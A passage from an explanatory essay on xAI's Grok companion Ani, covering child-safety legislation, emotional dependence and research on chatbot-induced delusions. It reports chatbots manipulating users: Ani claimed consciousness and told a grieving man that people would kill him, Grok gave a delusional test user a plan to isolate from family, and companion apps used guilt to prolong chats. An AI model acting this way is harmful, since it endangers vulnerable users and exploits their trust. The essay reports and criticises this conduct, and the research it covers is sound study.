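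The Grok tests give each side some support. Parental controls only help if the mode they turn on works, and Good Rudi failed with Kids Mode on. But Good Rudi was also the companion xAI offered to users it knew were minors, so better age checks alone would have sent more children to it.

The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026, as Senator Hawley's office announced, and two House members introduced a matching bill the same day. The full Senate had still not voted on the GUARD Act in early September, according to *AI Tech Can Leave Children Vulnerable*, an appeal for its passage. In August, a Senate committee approved other child-safety bills, some of which cover chatbots, but Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* describes a coming conflict with a House package that several senators called "toothless".

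In November, senators were hoping to pass some protections for children as part of the annual defence bill. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes a measure that would let more victims of abuse sue online platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated it. The measure would not ban companions for minors. If the GUARD Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

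## Emotional dependence, and whether a leading lab should build such personas

Days after the launch, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to do safety research at OpenAI, wrote that Grok's companion mode takes the worst existing problems of emotional dependence and "tries to amplify them". Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company in a way that the user finds hard to reduce, or that displaces other people. Barak's complaint about Ani, one of the companions, applies to adults as much as to children. Barak said he had been reluctant to post because he worked for a competitor, but that "it's not about competition", according to Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*.

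Samuel Marks of Anthropic, another competitor, called it reckless of xAI to release Grok 4 without documenting any safety tests. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was false to say the company had done no testing for dangerous capabilities. A published safety report would have answered Marks's criticism but not Barak's, because a company can thoroughly document a jealous-girlfriend persona and still release it.

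Barak was right about the design, since xAI specified a codependent relationship in its own prompt. It is harder to say whether Ani makes people dependent, because nobody has published a study of her users. The evidence comes from one well-documented case, tests of Grok without Ani, and research on other companions.

### The Hourican case

Adam Hourican, a former civil servant from Northern Ireland in his fifties, downloaded Grok out of curiosity in the summer of 2025. He lived alone, and after his cat died in early August he became "hooked" on talking to Ani. Within days she told him that she could feel and he could help her reach full consciousness. She also said xAI was watching them, and named employees who had supposedly discussed him at a meeting. When he searched for the names, he found real people. She also named a real company that she said was following him in Northern Ireland.

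About two weeks in, Ani told Hourican that she was fully conscious and could develop a cure for cancer, which had killed both his parents. One night in mid-August, she told him that people were coming to silence him and shut her down, and said, "I'm telling you, they will kill you if you don't act now." At three in the morning Hourican picked up a hammer, played Frankie Goes to Hollywood's "Two Tribes" to work himself up, and went outside, where the street was empty. He told the BBC, whose 2026 report Hiru News republished, that if a van had been there he would have smashed its front window.

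Hourican had no history of delusions, mania or psychosis, but by his own account Ani wasn't the only influence. A large drone hovered over his house for two weeks, and he filmed it. His phone's passcode stopped working, which he still can't explain. He smoked cannabis occasionally, though he had recently cut back. He came out of the delusion weeks later, after reading about people with similar experiences. xAI didn't respond to the BBC.

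He recorded many of the conversations and gave them to the BBC, so the account of what Ani said doesn't rest on his memory alone. It's less clear how much her persona mattered, since a chatbot evidently doesn't need a girlfriend persona to draw someone into a delusion. The BBC spoke to 14 people who had experienced delusions after using various chatbots. One of them, a Japanese neurologist the BBC calls Taka, used ChatGPT to discuss his work and came to believe he could read minds. He later attacked his wife and spent two months in hospital.

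Hourican's break from reality took days, while Taka's took months. The instructions telling Ani to "be human" and to love the user may have sped up Hourican's, but so may grief and living alone. His attachment to Ani did make the situation more dangerous, because he went into the street partly to protect her.

### Tests of Grok without Ani

Two studies suggest that the model underneath Ani was a poor choice for a companion. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), by a team from the City University of New York and King's College London, compared how five models responded to a delusional user. One researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, in a 116-turn conversation with an OpenAI model that ended with both treating reality as a computer simulation. The team then gave each model all of that conversation, the first 50 turns or none of it, followed by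 a test message. In some messages Lee declared his love for the AI, and in others he proposed to stop his medication or cut off his family.

Human raters, who didn't know which model had written which reply, scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky and protective behaviour:

| Model | Risk | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
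| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

Grok had the worst scores, and the BBC reported that it was the most likely to lead to delusion, but it wasn't significantly worse than Gemini or GPT-4o. Grok differed more clearly in how early it failed. With no earlier conversation to influence it, it scored 1.65 for risk and gave Lee a plan for cutting off his family that included changing his phone number.

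The researchers reached Grok through OpenRouter, an outside service that connects developers to many companies' models, and added no system prompt, so they weren't testing Ani. In one informal trial, Lee declared his love with no earlier conversation, and Grok answered that it had no emotions or consciousness. When the researchers reworded the message to call the model "Anima" and mention discoveries the two had shared, Grok replied, "I choose you back." The trial is relevant to Ani because a name and a little shared history were enough to reverse Grok's answer, and her prompt supplies a name, a life story and a love affair before the user types anything.

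The team collected only one reply for most of the study's tests, although repeating two tests gave similar results. A later paper, *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), points out that the study covered just five models and used a loosely controlled script. The paper also criticizes the study for not making the AI itself an object of the delusion, which seems unfair because Lee's chatbot claimed to be becoming conscious.

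*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) instead took excerpts from the real chat logs of 18 people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm, and had newer models write the next reply. Grok 4.20 showed relationship behaviours, such as professing romantic affection, in 53.4% of the relevant replies, compared with 27.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 11.1% for GPT-5.4. Grok also had the highest rate of facilitating self-harm or violence, at 11.6%.

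OpenAI and Google helped fund that work, and an OpenAI model graded the replies, agreeing with human judgement about 78% of the time. Those ties justify some caution about a result that favours OpenAI, but any bias in the grader toward OpenAI's models would not easily explain a gap of more than 40 points. The percentages don't describe ordinary use, because the team deliberately chose harmful conversations. xAI has since released newer models.

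### Studies of ordinary users

Most people who talk to a companion don't become delusional, and controlled studies have found much milder effects. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the companion had made no significant overall difference to loneliness, social health or relationships. In a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

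*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites work by De Freitas and colleagues in which talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, partly because users felt "heard". De Freitas also led an audit of six major companion apps. Five used manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt, when users said goodbye, and these tactics kept people talking longer.

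The experiment most relevant to Barak's charge is in Kirk, Davidson and colleagues' *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They adjusted a model's internal activity to create five versions, ranging from a cold one that avoided a relationship with the user to a very warm one that sought it. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,500 had a single conversation for comparison.

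The warmer versions were initially 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but their lead had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Attachment, however, grew. People who used the warmer versions were sadder at the prospect of losing the AI and more eager to seek AI companionship in future, yet their emotional and social health was no better. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more came to want the AI more while liking it less. When the conversations were also about personal matters, the figure was one in 11.

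That supports Barak's fear, because it shows that making a chatbot seek a relationship can create attachment without a lasting benefit. But attachment peaked at moderate warmth, and the most intense version put people off. Ani is very intense, so she may put off many of the people who try her. Those who stay could be the people most drawn to an intense relationship, and a study of the general population is limited evidence about them.

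Longer-term evidence is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The links were small. The researchers measured chatbot use and time with people in the same follow-up survey, so isolated people may have been turning to chatbots rather than becoming isolated by using them.

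### Would companions make people withdraw?

Mike Solana, editor of the technology publication Pirate Wires, made the most alarmed case against Ani. In an essay of 22 July 2025 he predicted a "Goonpocalypse", from internet slang for compulsive masturbation, and recalled a *Star Trek* episode in which a civilisation was destroyed by a game so enjoyable that people stopped having children. His own experience with Ani is more persuasive than his forecast. She made him blush within a few sentences, and he didn't try hard to get her to undress because it felt "sort of rude to ask" (Pirate Wires, 2025). Although he knew she was software and was reviewing her for an article, he treated her with some of the tact he'd show a person.

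The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Solana's argument followed the usual pattern of a moral panic. Solana had even asked whether the telephone atomised society. Specialists disagree about whether emotional reliance on AI differs fundamentally from earlier dependence on technology. When thirteen researchers discussed the question at a 2025 workshop, slightly more said no than yes (Princeton CITP's *Emotional Reliance on AI*).

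Solana was probably wrong to focus on sex. Fewer than 4% of the continuing users in Zhang and colleagues' survey described a chatbot as a romantic or intimate partner, while 42% described one as a supportive companion. If companions draw people away from each other, comfort may be a bigger reason than pornography. Mowshowitz likewise said he was much more worried about the rest of the companion experience.

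In an August 2025 post on X, Musk said that AI would, counter-intuitively, raise the birth rate, and that xAI would program it that way. He didn't explain how. Most plausibly, a companion would give shy people practice and then encourage them to meet someone. Ani does nearly the reverse, since her prompt makes her extremely jealous and her affection score rewards romantic attention to her. xAI would have to write a very different character to test Musk's idea.

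Mowshowitz thinks developers could design AI partners that encourage users to make friends, go outside and advance their careers, and he sees Ani as a poor example of what companions could be. The investor Byrne Hobart objected that users would leave for a companion "who loves them just the way they are". Mowshowitz accepted that some would, but argued that a company with a good reputation could keep many of the others.

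The experiment by Kirk and colleagues gives him some support, because people came to like the less clingy versions more over time. But companies often choose between models by asking users about single conversations, where the clingy version looks best.

### Adult freedom and seemingly conscious AI

The simplest defence of Ani is that adults may spend their free time as they like. Sexual fiction is legal, most companion users in the controlled studies showed no measurable harm, and some lonely people get comfort from a chatbot that they don't get elsewhere. A ban could also send users to smaller apps that attract less scrutiny.

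This is a good argument for letting adults have a flirtatious chatbot, but a much weaker one for the chatbot xAI built. An adult's freedom to choose sexual conversation doesn't require the character to start it "most of the time", to avoid asking whether the user is comfortable, or to throw jealous fits. xAI could remove all of these behaviours and still sell an adult product. Mowshowitz, who is unsympathetic to paternalism, makes a similar distinction about personalised AI in general. He objects to systems that maximise engagement and revenue at the user's expense, but not to those that serve the user's preferences.

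Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, considers "seemingly conscious AI" a more basic problem than sex or engagement. His August 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, warned against such systems, which imitate consciousness so well that people believe they are conscious. He expected believers to start campaigning for AI rights and welfare, whether or not the systems were actually conscious. He therefore argued that companies should build AI that doesn't claim to have feelings such as jealousy.

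A study by Kirk and colleagues offers evidence for his premise. After four weeks with a relationship-seeking model, participants were about 5 points more inclined, on a 100-point scale, to believe that AI really is conscious. A single conversation had no such effect. Hourican, who was ready to fight for Ani, is an extreme case of the same belief.

One objection to Suleyman's rule is that novels and games are full of characters who claim to have feelings, and nobody wants to forbid them. The rule would also exclude gentle companions that some people value. But a reader can tell a novel from real life. Nicholls told the BBC that an AI can confuse the two and start treating a person's life as the plot of a novel, while the user thinks the conversation is serious. An AI girlfriend who tells the user that her maker has sent people to kill him is a bigger problem than one who stays within her fictional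 story.

### What a frontier lab changes

Replika and Character.AI sold AI companions long before xAI did. xAI brought them to a large audience through X and an app that people also downloaded to ask ordinary questions. People have to seek out Replika, but Hourican installed a general-purpose chatbot out of curiosity and was talking to Ani within weeks.

Better models also make better companions, with quicker speech and more convincing replies. The programmer Sean Goedecke worried that large labs, which can afford to train models directly on user behaviour, could optimise for engagement more aggressively than any small company. Ani's attachment, now an act, could then be trained into the model, though no public evidence shows that this has happened.

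The same resources can also make a model safer, though. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became more protective as Lee's delusion deepened, while GPT-4o and Gemini became riskier. In 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Nicholls called this evidence that safer behaviour is technologically feasible, and said it was reasonable to hold AI labs to better practices. xAI trains its own models, so it can't claim to be unable to retrain them, as a start-up renting someone else's model might.

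Marks's complaint is also partly about public trust. People may reasonably assume that a company with a Defense Department contract has tested a chatbot before letting it tell a grieving man that it loves him, but xAI had published no evidence of such testing.

Goedecke also guessed that if the companions made money, OpenAI would follow, while Anthropic and Google probably wouldn't.

### What rivals did

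In an August 2025 interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that leaving a "sexbot avatar" out of ChatGPT was an example of putting users ahead of growth. But that October he announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, on the principle of treating "adult users like adults". He also said ChatGPT could act like a friend if the user wanted it to, but not to maximise usage.

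OpenAI did not launch its "adult mode" in December as planned, and by April 2026 it seemed to have paused the feature, according to Nicholls, who told 404 Media that features designed to increase intimacy could plausibly raise the risk of delusions. It's unclear whether the company still intends to release it. The original plan was narrower than Ani, because Altman promised to permit sexual writing rather than to supply a girlfriend persona that initiates it.

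Meta has come closest to xAI's approach. It put companions on Facebook and Instagram, and Mark Zuckerberg has promoted AI "friends" for people who feel they have too few (Public Citizen). In August 2025, Reuters published internal Meta guidelines that had allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026) grouped Meta with Replika and xAI as the industry's more daring and less scrupulous companies.

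Anthropic and Google have stricter rules on sex. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibits sexually explicit content, including erotic chats. In 2025, Google's policy for its generative AI prohibited content made for pornography or sexual gratification. In October 2025, Suleyman said Microsoft would not offer erotica either.

Those rules leave room for romance. Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*, describes Vera (a pseudonym), a 44-year-old Massachusetts woman who first used AI for jobs such as counting the calories in her dogs' food. In November 2025 she and a customised Claude called Theodore declared their love for each other. Theodore describes himself as "possessive, protective, devoted", which resembles the language of Ani's prompt. Anthropic doesn't sell a boyfriend persona, and Vera hadn't been looking for one. She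 said the relationship "just kind of happened".
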